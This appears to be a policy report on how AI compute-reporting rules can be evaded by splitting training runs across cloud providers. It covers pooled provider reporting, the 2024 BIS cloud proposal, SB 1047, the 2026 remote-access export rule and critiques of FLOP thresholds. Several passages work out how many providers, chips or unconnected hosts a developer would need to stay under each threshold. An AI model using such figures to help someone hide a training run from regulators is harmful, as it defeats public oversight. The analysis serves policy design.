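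Banks also report suspicious-looking activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. Because FinCEN receives reports from many banks, it can connect deposits that no single bank could.

Egan and Heim also draw a lesson from the early years of these rules, between 1972 and 1985, when regulators did not enforce the reporting duty and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reports rose sharply, and so did customers' attempts to avoid them. The same could happen with compute. Developers have little reason to split their runs to stay under a threshold that nobody enforces, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence about how they would behave under strict enforcement.

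US banks can also share information directly with one another under Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, the anti-terrorism law of 2001, which gives them a safe harbour from civil liability. According to the National Law Review, a bank that has flagged a customer's activity can use the programme to find out about accounts the customer holds elsewhere. McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* explains that a bank may share information with another bank even if it has no reason to believe the person is a customer there.

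Taking part in Section 314(b) information sharing is voluntary. FinCEN updated its guidance on 12 June 2026 to confirm that banks may share information in real time (Orrick, *FinCEN issues updated guidance for financial institutions*, 2026) and to state explicitly that they may share information about suspected fraud (Morrison Foerster, *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud*).

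A protection for cloud providers like the one section 314(b) gives banks would remove one legal obstacle to sharing information. But banks share information because they suspect a crime, while the largest developers rent from several cloud companies openly and for ordinary commercial reasons. If providers could share information only about customers they suspected, they would rarely have grounds to share anything about a divided run. A compute version of section 314(b) would have to let them share based on size alone.

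### Pooling information about customers near the threshold

Heim and colleagues admit that a single provider cannot solve the problem of split training runs. They consider it relatively straightforward for a provider to detect a run spread over its own data centres, because it can see all of them, but when a run is spread over competing providers, nobody has the combined data. They propose standard reporting and a secure way for providers to exchange information, so that figures from different companies can be added up.

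In a December 2023 comment to the Commerce Department, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) made the idea more concrete by recommending that providers share information about customers approaching the threshold. To limit what competitors learn, they suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. A provider would learn that one of its near-threshold customers was also a heavy user elsewhere, but nothing about its competitors' other customers.

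Whether this catches the example run depends on what "approaching" means. Each provider's share is 75 per cent of the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If providers list customers at 80 per cent, the higher of the two warning levels in the 2023 proposal, the developer appears on no list, but at 50 per cent it appears on all four. Any customer on two lists at the 50 per cent level must have used more than 10^26 FLOP in total, and the providers can know this without exchanging usage figures. To stay off every list at that level, the developer would have to split the run among seven providers, each with 4.3×10^25 FLOP.

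These percentages assume that providers know what share of peak speed the chips reached. If they cautiously counted every billed hour at peak speed, each of the four would record about 1.9×10^26 FLOP. All four would then start identity checks without sharing any information, and the developer would have to split the run across eight providers to avoid them. But this method would also flag customers who are well below the threshold, and many who are not training at all.

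Heim and colleagues also recommend measuring the rate of use as well as the total, to detect sequential division, where a customer uses a very large cluster for a short time and then moves to another provider. Suppose providers had to flag any customer with enough H100s to pass 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, which is about 32,000 at 40 per cent of peak speed. If the four providers take turns, each supplies 87,000 chips for 25 days and would flag the developer early in its turn. In parallel division, each supplies only 21,750 chips and none would flag the developer, so providers would still need to pool their reports to detect it.

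None of these methods gives the compute used to train a particular model. Pooled records show how much compute a customer rented in total, and the largest developers would pass 10^26 FLOP repeatedly because they also run models for the public. For a developer that already reports to the government, the records add little beyond a rough upper limit on what it could have trained. They are more useful when the customer is unfamiliar, because the government could see the same name on several lists and know whom to ask.

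### How many providers a developer would need

Heim and colleagues offer another reason not to worry too much about structuring. They argue that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much training compute as the last. If a government sets its threshold slightly above the largest existing models, the next generation will exceed it roughly tenfold, and a developer will need more than ten providers to keep each share below it. It would be difficult to find that many providers with enough chips, and harder still to do so unnoticed.

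To split a run equally and keep each share below the threshold, a developer needs more providers than the run's total compute divided by the threshold. The table gives the smallest number of providers for three sizes of run.

| Total training compute | Providers needed, threshold of 10^26 FLOP | Providers needed, threshold of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5×10^26 FLOP | 2 | 16 |
| 3×10^26 FLOP (the example) | 4 | 31 |
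| 10^27 FLOP | 11 | 101 |

The argument works for the run of 10^27 FLOP, which is ten times the American threshold, but not for the example, which is only three times the threshold. Four suppliers is a normal number for the largest developers. Eleven would be more than the number of main suppliers that either OpenAI or Anthropic has named, and thirty-one would be several times that number.

A lower threshold therefore makes structuring much harder, though by less than the table suggests, because the developer needs more providers but less compute from each. A share just under 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s for a hundred days, while a share just under 10^25 takes only about 2,900, which many more companies could supply. It is still hard to believe that a developer would coordinate one run across thirty-one companies just to avoid reporting it, especially when dividing a run among even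 a few providers has technical drawbacks.

The argument is also in tension with another part of the proposal. Egan and Heim want governments to review the threshold regularly and raise it if society becomes better at managing the risks. If the threshold stays fixed while models grow, developers need more and more providers to stay under it. Raising the threshold, even just to reduce the industry's paperwork, would make structuring easier. If it rose to 2×10^26 FLOP, the example run would need only two providers.

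### Objections and replies

Developers treat their compute use as confidential, and they have reason to, since several of the largest cloud companies build competing models. Heim and colleagues reply that providers can work from the information they already collect for billing and maintenance, without reading a customer's code or data. A provider could also keep the information to itself unless it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

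Pooling reports only about suspicious customers works well when one provider hosts the whole run. If the run is split among four, each provider sees an ordinary customer with an order below the threshold and has no grounds for suspicion. A pool that can find divided runs must therefore include customers whom nobody suspects, which weakens their privacy. Private set intersection reduces this loss but does not remove it. The pool would reveal little about Anthropic, whose suppliers are public knowledge, but a start-up that had kept its plans quiet might not want a cloud company to know that it was also renting thousands of chips elsewhere.

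Competition law is a more direct obstacle to an exchange between providers, because US antitrust law can restrict what information competitors share. Egan and Heim recommended that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission publish guidance on such sharing, or that Congress protect the exchange by statute. They were somewhat encouraged by a 2014 statement in which the two agencies said that a well-designed system for sharing information about cybersecurity threats would be unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

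The precedent fits poorly because information about hackers has little bearing on prices, whereas a provider that knows how much a customer buys from its competitors could use this to decide what to charge. It would be safer for each provider to report only to the government. Heim and Egan suggest this kind of reporting for a different set of figures, the amount of compute that each region of the world contracts for every six months. If it also covered customers near the threshold, the Commerce Department could add up the four shares without any provider learning about another's business.

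One-way reporting to the government is the better remedy for a split run, because it avoids the exchange of information between providers that competition law restricts and lets the government calculate the run's total compute. The drawback is that the government would then hold a list of the largest users of compute, most of whom are not suspected of wrongdoing. Heim and colleagues themselves warn that lawmakers must weigh new reporting duties against the risk of government overreach.

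Data-protection law raises a different problem. Heim and colleagues note that laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals and place fewer limits on data about companies. Those looser limits apply to a company's chip-hours, but identity checks also collect the birth dates and home addresses of its directors and owners. The European Court of Justice has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States because they did not adequately protect Europeans' privacy.

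Heim and colleagues propose that providers report instead to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, which could then exchange information with the US government. They do not mention that this could also help when a training run is split. If a French developer rented from four American providers, all four would report to the French government, which could add up the shares. A developer could defeat this by having subsidiaries in different countries sign the contracts, so the checks on beneficial owners would still matter.

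Compliance could also be expensive. Egan and Heim cite estimates that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in the United States in 2022 and $274.1 billion worldwide. They expect a compute scheme to cost far less because it would involve a handful of well-funded providers and customers whose training runs cost tens of millions of dollars. Their argument is convincing for a high threshold, but less so for a pool that lists customers at half the threshold or lower, because that would bring in more customers and smaller providers. Heim and colleagues warn that such burdens could strengthen the largest cloud companies by keeping smaller ones out of the market.

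American providers might also lose foreign business. Customers who dislike the checks could move to providers in countries without them, and the government would no longer be able to monitor those customers. Heim and colleagues propose international agreement, modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to set common standards against money laundering. They also consider making access to advanced chips conditional on joining, although they acknowledge this could harm the American chip industry.

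A pool can still work if some providers stay outside it. In the example, any two of the four providers together account for 1.5×10^26 FLOP, enough to show that the developer has passed the American threshold. Their total would be only half the real one, but a regulator would know to ask the developer for the full figure. If only one of the four belonged to the scheme, it would report at most 7.5×10^25 FLOP, and the run would stay hidden.

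The most serious weakness may be that some providers are not independent of the developers they would report on. Google trains its own models in its own data centres, and other cloud companies have close financial ties to the developers they supply. Heim and colleagues write that both sides then have strong incentives to collude on false reports, since both profit from rapid progress. They suggest whistleblower schemes, direct inspections and rules that keep providers and customers at arm's length. Splitting a run makes collusion slightly harder, because the developer would have to persuade several competing companies instead of one.

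No such pooled scheme appears to exist as of October 2026. Transformer describes one only as something the government could set up, and no law seems to have given cloud providers an equivalent of the banks' safe harbour. Even the export controls that concerned Egan and Heim in 2023 do not clearly cover chips that a foreign customer rents remotely, according to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*. That brief discusses a bill that would give the Commerce Department authority over such rentals.

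## Rules written for cloud providers, from the 2024 proposal to the 2026 export rule

American lawmakers and officials have tried three times to give compute suppliers their own legal duties. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 but never finalized it. California's legislature passed a bill later that year, and the governor vetoed it. The third attempt, a federal export rule, took effect on 19 November 2026. Both federal measures are aimed at foreign customers, so they would rarely apply to an American developer, however many providers it used.

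### Section 4.2(c) and the single data centre

The cloud-provider part of Executive Order 14110 relied on a different law from the developer part. According to the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023), President Biden acted under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. The emergency, declared in 2015, was foreign cyberattacks. IEEPA gives little power over purely domestic business, which probably explains why section 4.2(c) dealt only with foreign customers.

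Trump (2021) had already used the same powers against foreign hackers who rented American servers. His order, signed on the last full day of his first term, required the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies verify who their foreign customers were. Commerce had still not written the rule when Biden added AI training to the task.

Section 4.2(c) gave Commerce 90 days to propose a rule under which US cloud providers would report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The report would include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Foreign resellers of US cloud services would have to give the same information to the US provider.

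Commerce could decide which models counted. Until it did, the order's interim test for foreign customers of cloud providers covered a model only if its training required more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and took place on a cluster that met the order's definition for cluster owners, including its single-site condition. The test therefore covered only training in a single data centre. For American companies, the order had treated the model and the cluster as separate reasons to report.

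This made the test very easy to fail. As with the cluster owners' duty, the example run on 87,000 H100s would be too small, and the less efficient version on 116,000 chips would fail if four providers trained in parallel. It would fail even if a single provider split the chips between two buildings in different towns.

Sequential division is harder to classify. Each provider in turn would host all 116,000 chips on one site, which meets the cluster condition, and the model would require 3×10^26 operations in total, whoever supplied them. On paper, all four providers would therefore be hosting a reportable run, although each would perform only 7.5×10^25 operations and might not know that the training continued elsewhere.

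No provider ever had to apply the interim test, because section 4.2(c) only told Commerce to propose a rule.

### The January 2024 proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) combined the 2021 and 2023 instructions in a single proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which appeared in the Federal Register on 29 January 2024. Most of the proposal concerned ordinary cloud accounts, and only one section dealt with AI training.

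The proposal would have required every US cloud provider to run a written customer identification programme. For each foreign customer, the provider would have had to collect a name, address, email address, telephone number, means and source of payment, and the IP addresses used to access the account, and to identify the customer's beneficial owners. It would have had to verify these details, keep the records for two years after the account closed or fell out of use, and certify its programme to Commerce every year. American customers would also have had to answer some questions, because a provider cannot tell who is foreign without asking.

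Resellers were an obvious way around these checks, since a foreign company can buy capacity wholesale from an American provider and rent it to customers the provider never deals with. Under the proposal, a US provider could deal with a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran its own identification programme. The provider would have to give Commerce a copy of that programme within ten days of a request, and end the relationship if the reseller failed to fix serious faults.

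Under the AI section, a provider would have to report within 15 calendar days of a covered transaction or of learning about one. A foreign reseller would have the same 15 days to report to its US provider, which would have to pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. The report would include the customer's details, the estimated number of operations in the training run, its expected start and end dates, the type of chip, and the measures protecting the model's weights.

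The 2024 proposal came closer than any other federal text has to making cloud providers report training compute, but it did not contain a threshold. It covered models meeting technical conditions that Commerce would publish separately, so the final version might have dropped the single-site condition or kept it unchanged.

Under IEEPA, the maximum civil penalty was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For large compute contracts, the second amount is greater. If chips rented for $2 an hour, a quarter of the example run would cost about $104 million, and a provider that failed to report it could face a civil penalty of more than $200 million. A wilful violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison.

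Providers would not have had to report training runs that American customers carried out for themselves. The duty applied to transactions "by, for, or on behalf of" a foreign person, so a foreign developer could not have avoided it by asking an American firm to sign the contract. The reports would have covered a French or Emirati company's training run on American machines, but not runs by OpenAI or Anthropic, which would have reported for themselves under the developer rule that BIS proposed that September.

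### Compute bought from other providers

If the developer in the example were French and rented from four American providers, each provider would look only at its own transaction. The proposal did not require a provider to find out what its customer was renting elsewhere, and it set up no exchange of records through which a provider could learn this.

The proposal's wording could still cover a provider whose own share of a run fell below the threshold. It required providers to report a transaction that "results or could result" in the training of a covered model, and a quarter of a run over the threshold helps to produce such a model. The duty depended on knowledge, which the proposal defined as export law does. A company "knows" a fact if it is aware of a high probability that the fact is true, and officials can infer that awareness when the company deliberately avoids finding out. A provider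 whose customer had mentioned the other three contracts would probably have had to report. A provider that helped set up the links over which the four sites exchanged updates might have had to as well.

A provider that merely read in the press that its customer had several suppliers would have had a much weaker reason.

The required contents of the report might have revealed the rest of the run. The provider would have had to ask the customer for the run's expected end date and estimated number of operations, because billing records do not show them. An honest customer, asked about the whole run, would have answered 3×10^26, and that single report would have shown Commerce the full run. But the provider would have asked only if it had some reason to think the transaction was covered, and at 7.5×10^25 FLOP it could easily have decided that it had none.

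### Comments and present status

BIS asked for comments on the minimum standards for verifying customers, the procedures for restricting particular foreign customers or countries, and the definitions of the cloud and AI terms. It had already revised its plans in response to comments on a September 2021 notice.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank with no cloud business to protect, agreed in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that foreign attackers should not be able to exploit American cloud services. It argued, however, that several deficiencies would make the proposed measures ineffective.

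This objection is serious for cyberattacks. A hacker needs only a few servers, can pay with a stolen card, and can rent from a company outside the United States if American ones ask too many questions. Someone who wants 20,000 advanced chips has far fewer providers to choose from and negotiates a contract with a sales team, so false details are much harder to maintain. The AI section was probably the more workable part of the proposal, at least for training runs that aren't split across providers. Both parts would have the same commercial cost, since American providers would have to ask foreign customers for information that foreign competitors might not request.

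BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule based on the 2024 proposal. When Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, he also removed its instruction to require training reports. His 2021 order on customer identification appears to remain in force, so Commerce could still finalize that part of the proposal. The 2026 export rule did not revive the proposal, since it amends different regulations and imposes a different kind of duty.

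### California's duty on cluster operators

California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, included a provider duty that did cover American customers. The bill mainly regulated developers, but one section applied to anyone who operated a large computing cluster. The section defined a cluster using the same figures as Biden's order, but did not require the machines to be in one data centre.

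An operator's duty would begin when a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model", which broadly meant one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The operator would have to record the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. It would have to check again each time the customer came back for a similar amount of compute. It would also have to keep its records for seven years, give them to the state's Attorney General on request, and be able to promptly shut down any machines the customer used to train or run models.

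The bill did not require operators to send the state a report about each customer, so the Attorney General would have had to know which customers to ask about.

For a divided run, much depended on the bill's phrase about *enough* compute, which had no time period attached. A provider that rented out 21,750 H100s for 100 days could say that they would perform 7.5×10^25 operations, which is below the 10^26 threshold. But the same chips would pass the threshold if the customer kept them about a month longer, and their billed hours, counted at peak speed, already exceeded it. A cautious provider would have run the checks for either reason, while one that wanted to avoid the paperwork had a reasonable argument for doing nothing.

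The bill's best feature for detecting split training runs was the question about the customer's intentions. A provider cannot tell from its own chip-hours that a customer plans to finish the model elsewhere, but the customer knows, and a false answer would leave a record that investigators could later use. The duty to ask would have worked better for split runs if it had started at a lower level of use, as with the pool of near-threshold customers that Heim and Egan suggested. California's later law, SB 53, does not cover cluster operators.

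### Why rented chips became an export question

By then, federal officials were more worried about Chinese companies than about large training runs in general. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and in 2023 it extended the restriction to Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries. But BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

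As a result, a Chinese company could not lawfully buy an H100 but could, it seemed, rent thousands in a neighbouring country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose up the list of importers of advanced American chips as direct sales to China fell. Some of these chips were probably smuggled onward, but others went into data centres that sold computing time to Chinese customers.

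BIS first responded with guidance. In May 2025 it warned that supplying chips to cloud companies that train models for Chinese companies was a red flag for prohibited military uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. In January 2026 it made customer screening a condition of certain chip sales to China. Buyers must screen their users to keep prohibited parties from gaining remote access, according to the Federal Register (2026).

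The general rule came that November. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication and BIS is collecting comments afterwards. It uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" wherever earlier rules would have said "AI", because a recent executive order changed the government's term.

### The limit of 12 million aggregate TPP

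The new control, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to certain data centres outside the United States. It applies if the sender knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The embargo list has more than twenty countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

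Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the total for a group of chips. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s, or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, are enough to exceed the limit.

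Dividing 12 million by 16 converts that capacity to 750,000 trillion, or 7.5×10^17, operations per second. At the 40 per cent of peak speed assumed in the example, the chips would do 3×10^17 useful operations per second. Over a year, or about 31.5 million seconds, a customer just under the limit could perform about 9.5×10^24 FLOP. That is slightly below the EU's 10^25 threshold and about a tenth of the American 10^26.

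The figure depends on the number format. TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations, so it stays the same when halving the bit length doubles the speed. A FLOP count is not adjusted for bit length, so a developer that trained mostly in 8-bit arithmetic could perform up to twice as many operations within the same limit, or about 1.9×10^25 FLOP in a year.

This is still a useful amount of compute. A customer renting 757 H100s for a year would have about 6.6 million GPU-hours. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, used about 2.8 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a variant of the H100. But the limit is low compared with the example run, which would take more than thirty years on 757 H100s.

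It is also low compared with the limit in the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. The Biden administration issued that rule in January 2025, but the government never enforced it, and the November rule formally repeals it.

### The customer's customer

BIS extended the control beyond the company that signs the contract, because a restricted company could otherwise rent through a shell. According to the preamble, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule covers a data centre that serves an unrestricted customer if that customer is training models for a restricted company, "participating in the training" of such models, or providing models to one. A start-up in Singapore that rented 1,000 H100s to train a model for a Chinese client would fall under the control, although neither the start-up nor its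 host is Chinese.

If a Chinese company hired four foreign contractors to each train part of one model, none could claim to be outside the rule because it had trained only a part, since the rule also covers participation in training. The limit of 12 million would still apply to each data centre or group of linked data centres.

The duty to investigate falls first on the chip supplier. "Knowledge" here again includes awareness of a high probability. BIS expects the supplier to obtain enough information about how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether restricted parties directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the data centre will not or cannot provide this information, the supplier must treat that as a red flag. Unless the supplier resolves the red flag before shipping, BIS will presume that it knew of a prohibited use.

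Under the 2024 proposal, a cloud company that knew little about its customers had little to report, but under the export rule, a data centre that cannot answer questions may be unable to buy chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to obtain statements from customers about model training, write audit and termination rights into their contracts, and track the compute allocated to each group of customers across linked sites.

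The operator also has duties after delivery. If a data centre bought its chips for permitted customers and later starts providing more than 12 million aggregate TPP to a restricted company, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. This applies to whoever holds the equipment, even if they had no part in importing it. Even when a sale needs no licence, the supplier must warn the recipient that one may be needed later, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

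Data centres that were already serving restricted companies at this scale before the rule appeared have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) gives the deadline as 17 February 2027 and notes that a pending application is not enough. BIS says only that data centres that miss the deadline will "face future export restrictions", which is vague but a serious threat to a business that has to replace its chips every few years.

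### One customer, several hosts

BIS anticipated that an operator might put 700 chips in each of several buildings. The limit therefore applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones, even if the link is only digital. The rule defines linked data centres as facilities whose networks let them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". This test is much broader than Biden's interim one, which a provider's customer could avoid by using two buildings, and it treats one provider's connected sites much as Heim and colleagues wanted.

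It does not clearly cover a customer that rents from several unconnected companies. On the natural reading, each host counts only its own linked facilities, so a Chinese developer with 757 H100s at each of two unrelated hosts would be under the limit at both. The table shows how much compute the developer could assemble this way if separate hosts could work together as efficiently as one cluster, which is doubtful.

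| Unconnected hosts, each just under the limit | H100s in total | Training compute in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 757 | 9.5×10^24 FLOP |
| 2 | 1,514 | 1.9×10^25 FLOP |
| 11 | 8,327 | about 10^26 FLOP |
| 32 | 24,224 | about 3×10^26 FLOP |

BIS could argue that the hosts should be counted together in parallel division. The machines have to exchange updates throughout the run, so the hosts' facilities would be linked by sharing a workload over a digital connection. The hosts could reply that the definition concerns how data centres operate together, and that a customer who sends data between two companies over the internet has not joined them into one. The case for a link is very weak in sequential division, where the customer copies a file from one host to the next every few weeks. The definition does not settle the question, and a host may not know that the other hosts exist.

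Law firms have raised a related problem about several customers at one host. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s in the same data centre, each has 7.9 million TPP and together they have 15.8 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds that the rule leaves unclear whether the operator must combine them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists how the rule adds up compute among the issues industry should consider commenting on.

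An older control blocks some of these routes. Export law already required a licence to send advanced chips abroad "for" a company from a restricted country, and BIS now says that this has always covered chips in a data centre where such a company remotely uses more than 50 per cent of the compute. That test has no minimum size, so a Chinese customer using all of a 500-chip data centre would be under the new limit but over the old one. To avoid both, it would have to use no more than half of each data centre's compute and no more than 757 chips at each host. That is quite possible with two or three hosts but much harder with thirty.

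A chip supplier could in principle notice a customer renting from several hosts, which the hosts themselves cannot see. Nvidia or a large server maker sells to many data centres, and the rule makes it ask each of them about its customers. If five hosts named the same Chinese customer, the supplier would have reason to ask more. But the rule does not tell suppliers to compare the answers, and a host may be able to satisfy a supplier without naming every customer or saying how much each one rents. The customer's total could therefore go uncounted even if every host answered honestly and every supplier accepted the answers.

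None of this helps a restricted company that wants to train at the scale of the example. With 21,750 H100s at each of four providers, it would be about 29 times over the limit at every one. To split the 87,000 chips into portions that needed no licence, it would need at least 115 unconnected hosts. At this scale, a low capacity limit is more effective against structuring than any aggregation clause.

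### A licence, with few reports

The export rule is a licence requirement aimed at companies from restricted countries, and it does not require anyone to report a training run. 12 million aggregate TPP counts the same whether the customer trains a model, answers users' questions or leaves the chips idle. If the developer in the example is American or French and works for itself, none of its four providers has to tell BIS about the run.

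BIS reviews licence applications case by case, and an operator would presumably have to describe the customer and the computing capacity the customer may use in future. That description would not include the number of operations the customer has already performed.

The rule does contain two reporting duties, both about capacity or shipments. Suppliers need no licence if a restricted company uses the compute only for a commercial recommender system, such as the software that ranks products in an online shop, but they must tell BIS who the customer is and how much aggregate TPP the data centre provides. The second duty concerns shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which require a separate licence. Recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt from that requirement, but their suppliers must file monthly reports on the chips, their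 TPP, the parties and the destination. BIS will therefore learn what chips an American cloud company buys for a data centre in Malaysia, but not what training runs its customers carry out there.

The largest gap is inside the United States. National Law Review concludes that the rule does not by its terms cover compute rented from an American data centre, because the chips have not left the country. A Chinese company that rented 10,000 H100s in Virginia would not trigger section 744.24. Section 4.2(c) and the January 2024 proposal were meant to cover foreign companies using American providers, but the proposal has not been finalised and no reporting rule has replaced them.

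The legal basis may not hold either. BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it explicit power over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says this support suggests BIS thought it needed a new law, and questions whether the existing statute authorises every part of the rule. A court might accept the control on new shipments, which resembles ordinary export law, but reject the claim that a change of customer at a foreign data centre is a transfer of the chips. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027, and the final version of the rule could say whether a customer's unconnected hosts are counted together.

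## The view that compute is the wrong trigger

Most of the American and European rules base reporting duties on the number of operations used in training, whether the duties fall on developers or on cloud providers. Some critics think this is the wrong quantity to use, even if a government correctly adds up the shares of a run split across four providers.

### What a FLOP count leaves out

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in a 2024 paper that the link between compute and risk is unstable. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP assumes that training compute roughly predicts ability and that ability roughly predicts danger. The first assumption needs constant revision because training methods keep improving. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) quotes her objection that many improvements raise performance dramatically without adding to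 training FLOP, so thresholds do not capture them. It also quotes the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who argues that the European threshold rewards developers for getting a model under the line, even if the model is no less dangerous.

Pistillo and Villalobos support compute thresholds but acknowledge that they have loopholes. The simplest is fine-tuning, where a developer trains a model to just below the threshold and then continues with a further amount of compute that is also below it. It was unclear whether the 2023 order added the two together. They estimate that fine-tuning improves a language model's performance by about 2 per cent once it reaches 14.4 per cent of the original training compute, and they recommend counting it above 15 per cent. Under that rule, a developer that pre-trained at one provider and then used a third as much compute for reinforcement learning at another would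 have to add the two. California's SB 53 goes further and counts later training of any size.

Developers can also reuse a finished model. In knowledge distillation, a new model learns to imitate an existing one, which takes less computation than learning from raw data. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can cut compute by up to about a factor of ten. In model expansion, a developer enlarges a trained network and continues training it, which they estimate saves 20 to 76 per cent. They recommend that regulators account for both savings when calculating a model's compute.

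The hardest case for thresholds is computation that a developer moves from training to use. OpenAI's o1 models, released in 2024, reason at length before they answer and seem to do better with more time. Neither the 2023 order nor the AI Act counts this computation, because it happens whenever someone asks a question. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each answer can usually make up for a hundredfold cut in training compute. In mathematics and coding, developers can cut training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but each answer then needs 100,000 to a million times the usual compute.

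A hundredfold cut would reduce the example run from 3×10^26 to 3×10^24 FLOP, which is below both the American and the European thresholds. About 870 H100s could do that in a hundred days, and a single provider would see nothing unusual. But each answer from the model would then take hundreds of times more compute. The expense would be ruinous for a chatbot with millions of users, though perhaps acceptable to someone who wants a model to find a handful of valuable software flaws. These figures are rough because they come from experiments that were not designed to measure such savings, and Pistillo and Villalobos ask for better ones. But if they are even approximately right, a developer that wanted to avoid a report would have easier options than coordinating a run across four clouds.

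### Dean Ball's dilemma

Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, made a broader case in late 2024 in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in Hyperdimensional. He argues that compute keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more companies each year, including start-ups. A government can raise the threshold to exempt them, but developers also learn to train better models with less compute, so models below the new threshold will soon be as capable as those that prompted the original one. Ball's example is GPT-4, which he describes as having 1.8 trillion weights when it appeared in March 2023. Eighteen months later, he writes, models with 8 billion weights matched it on key benchmarks.

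The European threshold shows how quickly the number of models above a fixed compute level can grow. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, at the end of 2024, when they knew of none above 10^26.

Ball also discusses training across several data centres, which he calls decentralised training. Rules for cloud providers normally apply only above a threshold, to spare small customers the paperwork. In his view, anyone who wants to avoid the checks can see from a published threshold exactly how to do it, by splitting the run into pieces, perhaps as few as three or four, and keeping each piece below the threshold at any one facility. He was not very worried that OpenAI or its main competitors would do this, but he was worried that some other actor would. He conceded that nobody knew whether a developer could split training between data centres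 that belong to different companies.

This is a good argument against a threshold that each provider applies to its own customers, and it describes the four-provider example almost exactly. It is much weaker against a threshold that the developer applies to its own model. Ball does not separate the two cases when he concludes that the new methods undermine thresholds generally. His remaining point about developers is that a run spread over many sites is harder for the state to see, so a developer that lied about its total would be harder to catch.

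### Regulating the company

Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan have since proposed that the law should regulate the company rather than the model, which avoids several of the objections to a FLOP count. Such a law could still cover a company that spends billions on AI research if it distilled one model into another, moved computation from training to answering questions, or rented from eight cloud providers instead of one.

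A company-based trigger can cover a large firm whose models are harmless and miss a small one that has distilled something dangerous from another firm's model. Lawmakers have therefore tended to combine company size with compute, as California did when it reserved its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Utah's HB 286, which died in the state senate, used the same compute and revenue thresholds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

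The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. It uses dollar thresholds instead of FLOP to determine coverage. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that, for a system to be covered, its training must cost more than $100 million in computing at US cloud prices, and an operator that offers it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

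The cost test is in effect a compute threshold that changes with the price of compute. At $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million H100-hours, or about 7.2×10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent of peak speed. If the price halved, the same sum would buy twice as much compute. Ball noticed the same effect in the $100 million clause of SB 1047. Under the revenue test, by contrast, the bill does not cover a model that has not yet earned anything, however much compute went into it.

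### The June 2026 order and its secret benchmark

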